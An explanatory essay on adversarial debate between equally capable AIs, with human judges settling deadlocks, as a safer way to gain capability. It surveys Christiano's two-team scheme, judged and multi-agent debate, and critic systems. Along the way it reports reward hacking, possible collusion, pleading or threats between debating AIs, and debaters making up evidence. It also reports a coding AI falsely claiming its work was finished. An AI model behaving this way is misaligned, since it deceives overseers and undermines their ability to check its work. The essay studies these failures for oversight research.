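# Adversarial Dialogue Between Two Equally Capable AIs as a Safer Way to Gain Capability

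## What is the proposal, and where does it come from?

Adversarial dialogue between two equally capable AIs is a proposed way to get better work from AI while keeping people able to check it. The two systems challenge each other's answers, and humans step in when the systems cannot settle a dispute. The hope is that together they will reach results neither would reach alone, with more scrutiny than a single system would get while improving itself. The idea draws on research into supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors and into making groups of AI systems outperform individual ones.

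Suppose a clothing shop with two warehouses needs new software for online orders, and the owner asks two AIs, X and Y, for a design. X proposes one central database that both warehouses check before every sale, so that the shop never sells the same garment twice. Y proposes that each warehouse keep its own stock count and compare counts with the other every few seconds, so that sales continue when the link between them fails. Each then attacks the other's design. Y points out that a single broken database would stop every sale, and X adds a standby copy. X points out that both warehouses can sell the last coat in a given size between comparisons. Y concedes this and suggests that the central database give each warehouse a quota it may sell without checking first.

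That leaves the case where the link is down and a quota has run out. X would have the shop refuse the order, while Y would have it take the order and apologise if the garment turns out to be gone. Neither changes its mind in further rounds, because the answer depends on whether the owner would rather lose a sale or break a promise. The owner decides to refuse orders for wedding dresses and take them for everything else. The shop ends up with a central database, a standby copy, quotas and the owner's rule, a design that neither AI proposed at the start.

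The proposal has four parts, and all of them appear in this example.

- **Equal strength.** X and Y are peer-level: they have roughly equal ability on the task, so that neither can simply overrule or outwit the other. A much weaker Y would have missed the fault in X's design, and a much stronger Y might have talked X out of a sound objection.
- **Adversarial dialogue.** Each AI has instructions, or a reward, for finding faults in what the other says.
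- **Human resolution of deadlocks.** A deadlock is a dispute that the two AIs have not settled when the exchange ends. The owner had to think about one question and not about the whole design.
- **A result beyond either AI.** An engineer can arrange the other three parts. This one the engineer can only hope for, and test.

The proposal makes two claims that need separate tests. The capability claim is that the exchange itself adds something, so two AIs attacking each other's work reach better answers than either would alone. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes this claim strongly, saying that through debate and refinement, groups of AIs can reach solutions "that transcend what any single agent could produce alone". The safety claim is that capability gained this way is safer than capability a single system gains by improving itself, because an opponent exposes errors and people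 see the disputes. A related plan, in Weston and Foerster's *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), has humans and AIs do AI research together. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, on the book site If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, rejects the reasoning behind the safety claim. It argues that someone who cannot get good work out of one AI is unlikely to get it by adding more, and that every addition brings new points of failure.

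Either claim could be true without the other. An exchange might produce brilliant designs that no human can follow, or it might catch many errors without ever producing an idea that a single AI would have missed.

### Existing pairs of AIs

No single paper seems to set out all four parts together. The closest match is a working practice among programmers. UT Austin's *Models should verify each other*, a set of course slides from September 2026, teaches students to have Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex review each other's code. One AI builds, and the other reviews a record of the change. The reviewer can read the code but not edit it, and it isn't given the builder's diagnosis, which might anchor its judgment. It returns numbered findings, each graded by severity, and the builder must respond to each exactly once by fixing the fault, investigating it, acknowledging it, or pushing back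 with evidence.

In the slides' example, the reviewer objects that no test covers two customers who share a user number. The builder names a test that does, and adds that it fails against the old code, so it detects the problem. The reviewer checks this in the next round. The number of rounds is capped, and if a serious objection remains after the last one, a human receives the exact unresolved claim and decides. The practice has roughly the same equal strength, fault-finding and human resolution as the proposal. It is less ambitious, though, because it aims to catch errors in one AI's work, and most of the criticism goes in one direction.

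Some commercial products contain parts of the same arrangement. A research assistant from Microsoft has a feature called Critique, in which OpenAI's GPT writes a report and Claude reviews it. Another feature, Model Council, gives both models the same question and shows the user both reports, with a summary of where they differ, so the user can choose between them. OpenAI also offers a plugin for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. According to *codex-plugin-cc* (2026), one of its commands has Codex challenge design decisions and hidden assumptions in the user's current work.

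*Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (2025) describes the closest theoretical proposal, which is more extreme. Several isolated superintelligent systems, built to differ greatly from one another, modify themselves and verify one another's good behaviour. Humans take no part in the verification, whereas most of the safety claim for adversarial dialogue depends on their involvement.

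### Why a good score is not enough

The AIs in question are language models, or systems built around them. A language model is a program that takes text and computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Because the pick involves chance, one model can give different answers to the same question, and two copies of it can disagree. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI* that developers first train the model to predict a vast body of human writing, then adjust it in several stages.

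Many of those later stages use reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task and receives a numerical reward, and the training process adjusts the model's internal numbers to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward for an arithmetic puzzle can be based on whether the answer is right, but there is no such check for a business plan or a piece of advice, so the reward has to come from someone's opinion of the output.

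An AI can earn a high reward without doing good work. MIT Technology Review's *How can we be sure AI will behave?* gave the example of an AI that finds a way to "glitch" a computer game to get a higher score. Exploiting errors in the scoring to earn a high training reward is called reward hacking. When people do the scoring, the AI can exploit their errors, and an answer that only sounds right earns as much as one that is right.

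Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI work that the supervisor could not check unaided. Some work is hard to evaluate. BlueDot Impact's *Can we make AI systems safer by having them debate each other?* uses the example of a business growth strategy, and suggests asking two models for competing plans and then having them argue over the merits. Work can also be too plentiful to check. At OpenAI, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) observed in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that AI coding systems quickly produce more code than humans can thoroughly review, and concluded that automated reviewers must check it.

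### Christiano's two teams

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want), illustrates this difficulty in Arbital's *Adversarial collaboration* by imagining an employer whose staff are all much smarter than the employer. Some jobs are still easy to handle, such as designing a good layout for the components on a chip. If the employer can easily measure how good a layout is, they can test the proposals and pay for the best one.

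Now suppose the job is to design an AI that is smarter than anyone involved and will act on its own. The employer can run tests, but then the staff are rewarded for an AI that appears to share the employer's values while the employer is watching. Insisting on understanding each proposal first doesn't solve the problem, because the staff then use their ingenuity to be convincing. The employer could set the standard of proof so high that only good ideas pass, but Christiano suspects that this might take more work than coming up with the idea oneself.

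His remedy is to hire a second team. Team A tries to produce an idea that the employer thinks is good, and team B tries to convince the employer that it isn't. Most of the essay is about how this could fail.

The proposal uses equally capable AIs, but Christiano wanted the critic, team B, to be smarter than the proposer, team A, to know more, to have longer to think, and if possible to listen in on team A's deliberations. Two machines might even share the same mental state. A critic that knows everything the proposer knows is very hard to mislead. The drawback is that a much smarter critic may always find something wrong, even with a good plan. Christiano did not think this was a big problem. Team A could defend or repair the plan over several rounds of rebuttal, and the employer could demand significant flaws and accept a plan that team B can improve only slightly. Equally capable AIs would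 make endless objections less likely, but they would also provide less of the protection against deception that Christiano wanted.

Team B also has reasons to cheat. It may insist that the flaws are grave but too subtle to explain, or it may plead or threaten. For such cases Christiano allows a tie, in which the employer doesn't use the idea and still pays team B nothing. A tie is his closest equivalent to a deadlock. Unlike the clothing shop's owner, who picked a position on the disputed point, the employer sides with neither team. Forgoing the idea is a small loss when other ideas are available and a large one when team A has found something new.

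The most awkward problem is that the teams may care about more than winning. Team B might criticise an idea only weakly because it wants the employer to accept it. Team A, knowing this, might propose such an idea. The employer would then take the weak criticism as a sign that the idea is good, when both teams favour it for their own reasons. Christiano's description of this problem is an early statement of the worry about collusion, in which two AIs hold back criticism or coordinate for an end their overseers did not set. He proposes making the prize so large that both teams care much more about winning than about which ideas the employer adopts. This works only to the extent that the employer can control what the teams care about.

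He also replaces the proposers between rounds with a new, independent team, A′. If team A could earn more after the employer rejected its original plan, it would have a reason to start with a bad one.

Christiano is unsure what to reward team A for. One option is to reward it for a plan that sounds good to the employer before team B has spoken. Team A then has no motive to fix hidden flaws, and the employer may have to go through many rejected plans. A stricter option is to reward team A for a plan that survives team B's scrutiny. Christiano prefers the first option, if it works, because a plan engineered to survive team B may have problems that team B cannot explain. He also considers adding a better-equipped team C. It could attack plans that got past team B, without affecting team A's reward, or it could coach the employer beforehand and lose reward whenever the employer accepted a plan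 that team B later overturned.

Christiano does not call any of this a silver bullet. He writes throughout about trust, specifically how to get honest help from someone smarter than oneself. He does not argue that the two teams together will think of things that team A could not think of alone.

### From two teams to a training game

Christiano later helped turn the rivalry into a training method. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two AIs answer a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. In the paper's example, one AI recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge can weigh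 that last point, even though they may never have thought of passports.

Both sides now propose and attack, and making them equally strong takes almost no extra work because they are trained by self-play, in which a model improves by competing against copies of itself. Self-play produced AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi. Irving and his co-authors use Go to explain the appeal. A novice cannot tell whether AlphaZero's move is good, but another copy can show a countermove, the first can answer it, and so on until the game ends and the novice only has to count the score.

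The game is also constant-sum: the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, so one player's gain is the other's loss. (When the total is zero, as here, the game is usually called zero-sum.) In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, for example, if the judge is 75% confident in answer A, the debater for A gets a small positive reward and its opponent a small negative one. Within such a game, a debater never gains by going easy on its opponent, which directly answers Christiano's worry about team B. This doesn't address motives that reach outside the game.

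The 2018 plan differs from the proposal in two ways. First, humans, or a model that predicts their verdicts, judge every debate during training, not just the deadlocks, and afterwards the AI can answer without debating. Second, the hope was to get information far beyond the *judge's* abilities from debaters about as strong as AIs trained with no safety measures, not stronger. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a summary for general readers, lists among the limitations that debaters need more computation than AIs that just give an answer, and might fail to compete with cheaper and less safe methods.

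The capability claim comes from multi-agent debate, in which several AIs read and revise one another's answers and then agree or vote, with no outside judge. This differs from judged debate, in which two AIs argue before a judge who is usually weaker than they are. Quanta Magazine dates one early success of multi-agent debate to 2023, when researchers reported that several copies of a language model were more often accurate if they could debate and converge on an answer. The proposal takes the idea of including a human from judged debate and the hope of better answers from multi-agent debate, but evidence for one method does not automatically support the other.

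### Many models instead of one

The fullest argument that several AIs can find more than one comes from two philosophers, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*. Hard problems, they say, have many solutions that look promising but lead nowhere. Where investigators get stuck depends on their methods, so someone with different methods can often continue from the point where another stopped. They cite a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page that a varied group can be expected to outperform a group of experts if the problem is hard enough, and they add cases from the history of science. Rosalind Franklin's X-ray data revealed constraints on the structure of DNA that James Watson and Francis Crick, with different theoretical tools, could build into a full model. For decades most researchers blamed stomach acid for peptic ulcers, and the correct explanation, a bacterium,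 survived because a few dissenters kept working on it. In a varied group, some members can also be cautious while others pursue long shots, which a single investigator finds hard to combine.

Singer and Garzino Demo therefore think that asking one model to criticise itself is a poor substitute for using a second model, because the criticism comes from the same probability distribution that produced the mistake. If the model's training data had a gap about some chemical interaction, its criticism will generally have the same gap. They distinguish several ways to make AIs differ: more randomness in the choice of tokens, instructions to reason as, say, an economist or a political theorist, and different training data or a different architecture. They expect differences in data and architecture to be the most effective at preventing two models from making the same errors.

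This matters for the proposal because X and Y need to be different as well as equally strong. Two copies of one model are perfectly matched but share nearly all their blind spots, so it would be better for X and Y to come from different developers, if developers' methods differ enough. The argument rests on formal models and on human science, and it applies to language models only by analogy, though the analogy is reasonable. The two philosophers do include adversarial debate, in small teams without a hierarchy, where AIs look for flaws in each other's proposals and then help to rebuild them. The transcript of the debate would explain the result.

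Others propose a similar arrangement for safety reasons. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) observes that human institutions do not assume individuals are perfectly reliable; they have auditors check accounts that others prepared, and peer reviewers check manuscripts. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Eric Drexler objects to picturing all advanced AIs as one cohesive opponent, and asks under what conditions colluding would be a losing strategy for them. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, by the Google researchers Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), is the essay that comes closest to making the capability and safety claims together. They expect the next great rise in intelligence to be "plural, social", with conflict between AIs as a resource. They also want humans to remain in the loop, because they think no single concentration of intelligence should regulate itself.

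Part of their evidence comes from the reasoning of single models. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave 8,262 problems to DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models that write out long reasoning before they answer, and to ordinary models for comparison. They then had another AI label the reasoning. After a correction for length, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was about 35 percentage points more likely to pose a question and then answer it than that of DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base. QwQ-32B showed open conflict between viewpoints 29 points more often than its ordinary counterpart. When the researchers amplified an internal feature of a smaller DeepSeek model, one associated with expressions of surprise in conversation, the model's accuracy rose. They also trained small models with rewards only for right answers in the right format,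 and self-questioning and shifts of perspective still increased.

This is good evidence that something like argument helps reasoning. It is indirect evidence for the proposal, and could even count against it, because if one model already produces the argument internally, a second may have less to add. Singer and Garzino Demo would answer that the voices inside one model share its gaps. Which consideration matters more is an empirical question.

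Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, consider it an open research question how far a group of near-identical language models can achieve more than its members separately. They list coordinated groups of AIs as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, by which they mean a system more capable than large organisations of humans. The other routes are greater scale, new kinds of design, and AI that improves itself. They warn that self-improvement may stall without feedback that grows as fast as the system does, and an equally strong opponent is one candidate for such feedback. But they also note that present groups of AIs often gain from working in parallel rather than from real specialisation, because the specialists tend to be the same general model with different prompts.

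## Can two AIs that argue find answers neither finds alone?

Arguing can help two AIs only on questions that at least one of them would have got wrong. Suppose X and Y each answer 70% of a set of questions correctly, and their errors are independent, so Y is still right on 70% of the questions X gets wrong. Both are right on 49% of the questions (0.7 × 0.7), both are wrong on 9% (0.3 × 0.3), and exactly one is right on the other 42%.

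Suppose also that they never talk each other out of a right answer they share. If the exchange picks the right side of a disagreement with probability q, their joint accuracy is

0.49 + 0.42q.

When q is 0.5, the pair scores 70%, the same as either AI alone. When q is 0.8, it scores 82.6%. Choosing perfectly between the two answers would give 91%. To score higher than that, the pair has to find correct answers that neither AI started with.

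A third AI, equally good and independent, could break ties by answering the question without reading any arguments, which takes less compute than an exchange. On yes-or-no questions it picks the right answer 70% of the time, so the three together score 0.49 + 0.42 × 0.7 = 78.4%. An exchange therefore has to pick the right side more than 70% of the time to do better than one extra opinion. All these figures are optimistic, because real AIs share some of their mistakes, which leaves fewer disagreements to settle.

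Arguing could work better than a tie-break because it lets the AIs share information. One AI may know something the other doesn't, notice a mistake the other made, or have part of an idea that the other can complete.

### Pooling knowledge

Suppose two AIs, X and Y, are helping a hotel choose between two laundries, and both know that laundry A is cheaper than laundry B. Only X knows that A has twice delivered late, and only Y knows that A is about to lose its largest van. Neither problem alone outweighs the price, so both AIs start by recommending A. Then Y presses X to name A's weaknesses. X mentions the late deliveries, Y adds the van, and the two problems together outweigh the price, so they choose B. Neither AI began with that answer, so pooling what they know can take a pair past the 91% ceiling.

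Psychologists call this kind of problem a hidden profile. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) defines it as a problem in which no member of a group can work out the right decision from their own information, but the group can by combining everything its members know. As a rough guide, an AI given all the facts should solve the task at least 80% of the time, and AIs with only their own share should solve it at most 20% of the time before they talk.

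People are bad at these problems. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis that found groups of people talk much more about facts everyone already has than about facts only one member has. The paper also reports that groups of language models repeat many of these failures, and that adding AIs or rounds of discussion does not guarantee better reasoning. HiddenBench tests for these failures with 65 hidden-profile tasks, in which each AI gets some shared information and one private clue.

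Talking can make things worse. In *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue*, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür (2026) ran two simulated household robots that started in different rooms, each aware only of what it had seen. Some tasks needed both robots, because only one could clean things or switch them on. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet controlled the robots, they succeeded at 70.6% of the tasks without communicating and 52.9% when they could send each other messages.

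The messages stopped the robots from getting in each other's way. Without them, both robots chose the same action on the same object in 94% of their joint decisions, and with them in under 2%. But of the 511 mentions of objects in the messages, 337 were of objects neither robot had seen, and only 59 told the receiver about an object only the sender had seen. In one task, both robots came to believe they had finished, though they completed nothing. When the researchers left the unseen objects out of their analysis, the messages did bring the robots' knowledge closer together, as the theory of pooling predicts.

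The models date from 2024, and current ones may invent less. The robots were also cooperating, and neither had instructions to doubt the other. An AI told to ask "have you actually seen it?" might have removed many of the false mentions, but the study did not test this.

### Catching errors

Some mistakes are easier to spot than to avoid. Suppose a proof has 20 steps and its writer gets each one right 98% of the time. The whole proof is then correct only about 67% of the time (0.98^20). A critic only has to find one bad step and say what is wrong with it. This narrows the dispute from the whole proof to that step, which the writer can then repair or defend.

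This affects how to combine several opinions. Suppose a critic has a 40% chance of noticing a particular error each time it reads the proof. If it reads the proof three times and the majority verdict decides, it catches the error only 35% of the time, because it has to notice the error in at least two readings. If one objection is enough to reject the proof, it catches the error 78% of the time, but it also rejects more good proofs. A critic that wrongly rejects 5% of good proofs in a single reading would reject 14% over three readings.

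Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions*, found this pattern in practice. Majority voting barely improved proof checking, while rejecting a proof after any objection improved it steadily as the number of readings grew. Strong and weak models accepted correct proofs at almost the same rate but differed in how many errors they found.

Huang and colleagues also checked GPT-5's objections to 20 proofs that human graders had marked as correct. In nine proofs GPT-5 had found a critical error that the graders missed, in another nine it had found a minor one, and only two objections were nonsense. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much smaller model, 13 out of 15 such objections were nonsense. The sample is small, but it supports requiring the two AIs to be equally capable, because most of a weak critic's objections are useless to the writer.

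Some systems, unlike the one in Huang's experiments, send the critic's objections back to the writer. In one, some copies of GPT-5 wrote proofs and others checked them. They solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and settled about a third of 66 conjectures in number theory. Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, verified the final proofs, and a person confirmed that the Lean version stated the right problem. The proofs can be trusted, but we can't tell from the totals how many GPT-5 would have found without a critic.

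Aletheia, a mathematics system from Google DeepMind, also writes, checks and corrects its own proofs in a loop. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that it went through 700 open problems and solved four by itself, and that experts confirmed the solutions were correct and previously unrecorded.

Block's *Adversarial Cooperation In Code Synthesis* (2025) describes g3, a tool in which one AI, the "player", writes code and another, the "coach", checks it against a page of requirements, usually for up to ten turns. The coach ignores the player's reports of success. In one case the player said it had finished a calculator service, but the coach found that the service lacked the required secure connections.

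Block, a payments company, then had g3 and five other coding tools each build a program for browsing the history of a code repository. It rated g3's program 5 out of 5 for completeness. The next best program scored 4.5 and came from Goose, which also ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. But g3 took about three hours, compared with about seven minutes for Goose.

Block also ran g3 without passing on the coach's feedback. The player went through four rounds, found things to improve in each, and ended with a program that could not load a repository. Extra rounds alone were not enough, so the criticism seems to have mattered. But this was one run of one task, and Block, which built g3, graded the result.

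*The Kitchen Loop* (Roy, 2026), a case report covering far more code, describes seven weeks in which AI agents made over 1,094 changes to two pieces of software. Before each change went in, AIs from other developers, including Codex and Gemini, challenged it. Roy's tests found no change that broke something that had worked before. Roy gives a good reason for using outside critics: at one point, 38 of the author's own tests passed although the feature they covered did not work at all. But Roy did no comparison run without the critics, so it is unknown how much they helped.

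### Arguing compared with voting

Most of the controlled evidence comes from studies of multi-agent debate. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) found that debating copies of a model beat a single copy on six tests, even when the single copy reflected on its own answer. The result made the method popular, but it didn't show whether the discussion helped or whether asking several copies was enough. Self-consistency, which means asking one model the same question many times and taking the most common answer, also raises accuracy.

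Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the effect of voting from the effect of debate. They recorded the majority vote among five copies of a model on their first answers, then let the copies debate. Across seven tests, one copy of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.1%. The vote before debate scored 76.9%, and two rounds of debate lowered that to 73.8%. Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.0% alone, 72.4% with the vote and 69.3% after debate.

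Plain arithmetic has a large effect on the Qwen average, because the vote scored 99% on it and the debate 76%. Across the other six tests the two methods were level, at 73.2% and 73.4%. The Qwen results therefore suggest that debate added nothing to voting, but not that it did general harm. For Llama, the vote stays about 2.5 points ahead even without the arithmetic. A larger Qwen model with 32 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) gave a similar result on school maths problems: 75.7% alone, 94.3% for the vote and 94.0% after two rounds of debate.

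Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. Picture an AI's opinion as an urn with seven white balls for the right answer and three black balls for a wrong one. It answers by drawing a ball at random and putting it back, so it is right 70% of the time. After each round it looks at another AI's answer and adds a ball of that colour. If the other AI is also right 70% of the time, then the urn has a 70% chance of holding eight white balls out of 11 and a 30% chance of holding seven out of 11. The expected share of white balls is

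0.7 × 8/11 + 0.3 × 7/11 = 0.7,

which is exactly what it was before. Mathematicians call a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value a martingale. Some debates move towards the truth and others move away from it, and on average these movements cancel out. In the example of X and Y, that means q is 0.5.

The proof assumes that the other AIs are right as often, on average, as the one that is updating, and that an AI responds only to which answers the others gave, not to their reasons. Adversarial dialogue relies on good objections persuading more often than bad ones, which would tend to raise the share of white balls in the urn. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out gains from argument, but it shows that they have to come from the quality of the arguments. In the experiments, the average accuracy of the five copies hardly changed from round to round, so the reasons seem to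 have made little difference for these small models.

Choi and colleagues then stopped the copies from abandoning correct answers, which raised accuracy on formal logic problems after five rounds from 50.0% to 68.3%. Nobody can do this in real use, because it requires knowing the answers. A practical version, in which a copy keeps its answer if the majority agreed with it, raised the two-round Qwen average from 73.3% to 76.3%, still slightly below the plain vote.

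Debate can also make answers worse. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) tested groups of three models drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, comparing each group's majority vote before and after two rounds of debate. All ten combinations of models did worse on common-sense questions after debating, though six did better on school maths problems. The largest fall was on a test of general knowledge, where a group of one Llama and two copies of the weaker Mistral went from 40% to 28%. Many models dropped correct answers to agree with the others.

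With three copies of GPT-4o-mini, the strongest of these models, scores changed by less than one point on every test. So the worst losses came from weak or badly matched groups, which the proposal would avoid. The instructions also differed from the proposal's. Wynn and colleagues told each model to use the others' reasoning "as additional advice" and give an updated answer, which invites agreement, and they didn't assign any model to find faults.

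### The same computing cost

Debate uses more computation than a single answer, so a fair test compares it with other uses of the same amount of computation. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, ran the largest test of this kind, with 23 small open models. They compared three copies of a model debating for three rounds, which produces nine answers, with a vote among nine separate answers. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compared debate with letting each copy correct its own work alone, and *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) compared debate with self-consistency across a range of computation budgets.

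| Comparison | Without dialogue | With debate |
|---|---|---|
| Ferreira and colleagues: copies of one model, average of 23 models | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| Ferreira and colleagues: teams of three different models | 89.4% | 88.4% |
| *The Cost of Consensus*: copies of Qwen2.5-32B | 63.0% | 58.6% |
| *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*: best result within the budget | 68.7% | 70.0% |

The tests differ from row to row, so only the two figures within a row are comparable. The method without dialogue did better in three of the four rows, and two of those would look worse for debate if the comparison accounted for all the tokens used. In the study by Ferreira and colleagues, the debating copies produced as many answers as the vote but used 3.4 times as many tokens in total, because they also had to reread one another's text. In *The Cost of Consensus*, debate used 3.1 times as many tokens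 as self-correction. That result comes from a single test with three runs of 100 questions.

Ferreira and colleagues also found that an AI switched from a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and from right to wrong in 4.0%. So about 66% of the switches between right and wrong answers were corrections. This figure is only loosely comparable to q in the example of X and Y, but it is close to the 70% that a third opinion achieves there, which helps explain why debate and voting give such similar results. Nearly all of the improvement came from the first exchange of answers.

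They also found a flaw in the measurements. A debate transcript gets longer every round, and when it reaches the limit on how much text a model can take in, the model returns an empty answer, which counts as wrong. One reasoning model scored 24% with a short limit and 82% with a long one. Debate appeared 1.8 points worse than voting before they corrected for this, and the two were equal afterwards. Older studies that did not check for empty answers may have made debate look worse than it is.

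Argument helps people, and one reason it doesn't help AIs more may be that a reasoning model already argues with itself. A second AI would have to bring something the first lacks, and a copy may have little to add. Kim and colleagues call this internal argument a "society of thought". They also found that models learned reasoning faster after practising on examples written as conversations than on monologues. In experiments by Ferreira and colleagues, the most effective single measure was to have a model reason at length several times and take a vote over the attempts.

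### Different models

Different models make different mistakes. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) had six models look for errors in answers that GPT-4 had written. For each pair, they calculated how many of the better model's errors would disappear if someone always picked the right side of a disagreement. The reduction ranged from 18% to 77% and was larger for models from different companies. For X and Y in the opening example, it is 70%, since errors would fall from 30% to 9%. Some real pairs therefore come close to the reduction for X and Y, while others share most of their mistakes.

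Using different models also helps in practice. The system in *HCP-MAD* (2026) combines debate and voting among different models. When copies of one model replaced the mixed team, accuracy fell from 86.3% to 82.8% on a test of general knowledge and from 54.0% to 48.0% on hard science questions. According to Ferreira and colleagues, the models don't need to talk to get this benefit, at least when they are small. In 80 teams of three different models, voting beat debate by about one point, and in teams of four the two methods did equally well.

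Chen and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion, and the way the AIs talked seems to explain the difference. The researchers tried three sets of rules, and one of the two models also acted as judge. Under competitive rules, each AI had to defend an assigned answer. Under consensus rules, the AIs tried to agree. Under collaborative rules, each AI looked for weaknesses on both sides, admitted when the other was right, and supported its claims with quotations that a program checked against the source.

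GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B were about equally good at the task. They scored 81.0 and 77.3 on their own, on a 100-point scale that gives extra weight to catching errors. Together they scored 83.5 under the collaborative rules, 82.1 under the consensus rules and 62.1 under the competitive rules. The competitive debaters made up evidence and overstated their case, and more rounds made the results worse. The collaborative rules also beat voting and self-consistency with the same resources.

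Part of the damage came from forcing the AIs to argue even when they had agreed at the start, which made one of them defend an answer it did not hold. Limiting the competitive debates to real disagreements improved their scores, but not to the level of the collaborative debates. This suggests asking X and Y to find faults without requiring them to win. The gain over the better model was only two or three points, and the models are now old. The evidence on whether the partners need to be equally strong was mixed. GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse with a much weaker partner than alone, while Llama did better with the same partner.

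Research mathematics provides the clearest sign that today's leading systems could complement each other. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (February 2026) published ten questions from their own work whose answers they had not made public. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, OpenAI's model appeared to solve five of them and Google's Aletheia six, although experts disagreed about one of Google's proofs. Together they solved as many as eight, at least in part.

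So both systems solved about three of the problems, only OpenAI's solved another two, and only Google's solved another three. We would expect this if their errors were independent. One system failed on half of the problems and the other on 40%, so both should fail on 20%, or two out of ten. Ten problems are too few to establish independence, but the best possible combination of the two systems would have raised the score from six to eight.

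But the two systems did not have a dialogue, and choosing the right proofs would have been hard. The mathematician Daniel Litt told Scientific American that the models had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". One of Aletheia's attempts at the seventh problem contained a well-hidden fatal error. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) explains that GPT-5.4 had difficulty stating exactly what was wrong and tended to object to a harmless assumption instead. To test whether the model could find the real error, the researchers cut the text down to the faulty proof and stated the assumption explicitly.

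First Proof also included some dialogue between models, with modest results. The best public models solved two of the problems in the organisers' own tests. During the week of the challenge, amateurs and professional mathematicians linked several models into networks that discussed proofs and looked for mistakes. Together, these efforts solved one more problem. We don't know whether the companies did better because of better unreleased models, better internal systems of the same kind, or undisclosed human help (Google said its team gave none), so we can't attribute their lead to dialogue.

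### Answers neither AI started with

The most ambitious part of the capability claim concerns the last 9% of questions, where X and Y both start out wrong. Pooling facts can solve some of these, as with the laundries, and combining ideas could solve others. Suppose X and Y propose plans that fail for different reasons, and each explains exactly where the other's plan fails. One of them then looks for a way to combine the parts that still work, as when Y turned the shop's central database and separate stock counts into a system of quotas. This requires specific criticism, and each AI must be able to build on a plan it has just criticized.

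A good test would count how often two AIs that both begin with a wrong answer end with a right one, and compare that with how often they find a right answer by trying again alone. Most studies report only final accuracy, which doesn't distinguish finding a new right answer from choosing one that an AI already had. Ferreira and colleagues come closer to this test by reporting how often debate overturned a wrong first-round majority, which was 64% of the time in their mixed teams and 43% in teams of copies. But in a team of three, one member can still have the right answer when the majority is wrong, so some of these teams chose an existing answer rather than finding a new one.

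A method called mixture of agents combines answers more directly. Several models answer a question, and further layers of models then read all the answers and write better ones. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* compared this method with debate and self-consistency. Mixture of agents scored highest, at 71.4%, and was still improving at five models and four layers, when the other two had levelled off. Merging answers may therefore be a better use of several models than arguing about them, although this score also doesn't show whether the models produced new answers or chose well among existing ones.

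Open-ended problems leave more room for new ideas, but their answers are harder to mark. Cox (2026), in *Dialogical Reasoning Across AI Architectures*, had Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o take turns defending and criticising a plan for making AI safe. Claude mostly asked how anyone could verify that an AI had acquired good values, while Gemini raised bias and GPT-4o raised the cost of running the plan at scale. Cox reports that the final rounds produced positions that neither side had held at the start. Nobody tested whether these positions were any good. Claude was also the official monitor of the discussions.

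Telling AIs to criticise each other does not guarantee that they will change their minds. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had small groups of recent models, including several from the GPT-5.6 family, discuss 50 political and social questions. With friendly instructions, the models strongly agreed with each other in 71% to 96% of their replies, depending on the group. With hostile instructions, this fell to between 10% and 19%. Yet in over 90% of cases, a model ended with the answer it started with. This was not a mistake, since opinion questions have no correct answer. But if AIs behave the same way on questions that do have one, hostile instructions would produce more deadlocks without better answers.

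Criticism can also keep an AI working on a plan it should give up. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes an AI agent that its developers tried on 33 research problems, most of them from mathematicians at ETH Zurich. The agent often tried to patch the same flaw in a proof over and over without getting closer to a complete solution. This diagnosis came from a model that read the logs, and the developers advise caution about it. If the diagnosis is right, the agent reached the kind of impasse where Singer and Garzino Demo would expect a second AI with different methods to be most useful.

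## Why should honest argument beat misleading argument?

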